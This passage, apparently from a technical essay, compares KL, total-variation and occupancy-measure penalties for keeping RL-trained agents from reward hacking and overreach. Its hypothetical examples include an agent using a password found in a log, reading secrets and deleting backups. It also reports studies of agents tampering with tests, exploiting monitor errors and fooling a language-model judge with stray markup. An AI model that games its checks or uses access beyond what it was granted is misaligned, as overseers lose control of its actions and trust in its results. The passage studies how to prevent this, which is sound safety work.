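Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice. The choice mattered in the glucose simulation, where a chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −47.5 at a coefficient of 0.01 but −113.3 at 0.05, much worse than the reference policy. None of the environments tested whether an agent stayed within its permissions.

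### A distance that makes overreach easier

Replacing KL with another distance can weaken the brake. Cohen and colleagues analyzed a limit on total variation distance, under which the best policy raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose training has made some less rewarding action more common, and we move a tiny amount of probability ε from it to a best action. Taking ε from the less rewarding action brings the policy closer to the reference policy by ε, and adding it to the best action takes the policy at most ε further away. The new policy is within the same limit and gets more reward, so the trained policy can't have been the best one.

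An agent that needs a figure from a locked file could use a password from a log, which has the highest reward and a reference probability of 1%. It could also keep asking the owner until an answer comes, which has a slightly lower reward and a reference probability of 4%. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, the agent moves five percentage points from its lowest-scoring action to using the password, which raises that probability to 6% and leaves persistent asking at 4%. The increase would still be five points if the password had started at one in a trillion, because total variation depends only on how much probability moves and ignores the likelihood ratio.

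The theorem holds even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. The result is harmless if the most rewarding action is also acceptable.

### What language-model agents would need

Penalizing changed outcomes first requires a description of the agent's state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a language model's state is everything it has written so far, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the ordinary token-based divergence. The same holds when tools return unpredictable results, provided the state includes all of those results, because the environment's probabilities cancel. The researchers expect the two penalties to differ once language models use tools over many turns, but this will happen only if developers define the state so that different texts with the same effects count as the same state.

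A description of the resulting state might cover files, permissions and network connections. Changes to anything it leaves out carry no penalty. For example, copying a secret may change no file, so a description that covers only files would miss it. Too much detail brings back the original problem of penalizing harmless differences, because an agent that gives a temporary file a new name would seem to have reached a state never seen before.

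Occupancy measures also give little weight to brief violations, because they weight each state by how long the agent spends in it. Suppose an agent reads a secret at one step of every 1,000-step trajectory, and the reference policy does so in one trajectory out of 1,000. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats if we count whole trajectories, but the occupancy KL is about 0.006 nats if we count steps equally. Chi-squared also shrinks about a thousandfold. Developers could avoid this by recording the act permanently, for example with a marker that stays on once the agent has read a secret.

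A short list of such markers may be the most practical version. Suppose the penalty depends only on whether the agent has used a credential it wasn't given. At β = 1, the ideal policy would use permitted means 99.9% of the time on the possible task, because learning the permitted route would add no penalty. On the impossible task, overreach would rise only from 0.1% to 0.27%. A token-based penalty of the same strength limits overreach just as well, but the agent then succeeds by permitted means only 23% of the time. Unlike a fixed penalty for each marker, this one would stay small on tasks where the reference policy regularly does what the marker records. But developers would have to decide which effects to record.

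The second requirement is enough data from the reference policy. Developers would have to run the reference agent on the training tasks, often many times, whereas a token-based penalty needs only the reference model's probabilities for text the trained agent has already produced. Those runs may contain neither a successful solution to a hard task nor a break-in, and a discriminator's estimate of which is further from ordinary conduct would then be a guess.

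*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach with algorithms that optimize for the worst case. It also analyzes how many samples a discriminator needs to estimate occupancy, and finds that the error depends on the network's complexity rather than the number of possible states. This is encouraging for large environments, but the analysis assumes that the network can represent the true ratio, which is far less certain for a file system full of text than for a patient's glucose level.

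The discriminator also has to keep working while the agent trains against it. Wong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning exploited their monitors' recognizable errors. Updating the discriminator throughout training, as ORPO does, should help, and it worked for Damani and colleagues on test tampering. But an agent could still find a harmful state that looks ordinary in the chosen description, and updating the discriminator wouldn't reveal a difference that the description doesn't record.

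*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a method that needs no handwritten description. It penalizes drift in a reward model's internal representation, which leaves the policy freer than a token-based KL penalty does. The representation comes from an information bottleneck, a training method that keeps what helps predict human preferences and discards the rest. For an agent, it might discard evidence of overreach if the people giving preferences never saw it. The method was designed for preference training, where token-based penalties can also work against some hacks. For example, Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty as well as gradient regularization prevented excessive hacking of a language-model judge. The unregularized model had fooled the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, which are unusual as text, whereas an agent's command to delete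 backups may look normal.

Even an accurate occupancy penalty may have no suitable weight λ. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in grid worlds with three policies: a safe starting policy, one that hacked the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. The paper checked each of ten seeds for a λ that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, and in many cases found none.

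A small example shows why. Suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 0 and a divergence of 0, the good policy has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy has a reward of 3 and a divergence of 4. The good policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 0.5 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 1, so no λ makes it the best of the three. If the hacking policy's divergence were 8, any λ between 0.33 and 0.5 would work. The test compared three fixed policies, so training with the penalty might have found a better compromise. But it shows that a penalty on outcomes still works only if overreach is much further from the reference policy than useful improvements are.

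None of these studies trained a language-model agent with tools under an occupancy penalty. A first experiment could run the agent in a sandbox that records a few effects, such as credentials used, files deleted outside the working directory and connections to unapproved addresses. Counting how often each combination of effects occurs under the trained and reference policies would make a discriminator unnecessary. It would also show directly whether the agent can still learn when the penalty on those effects is high.
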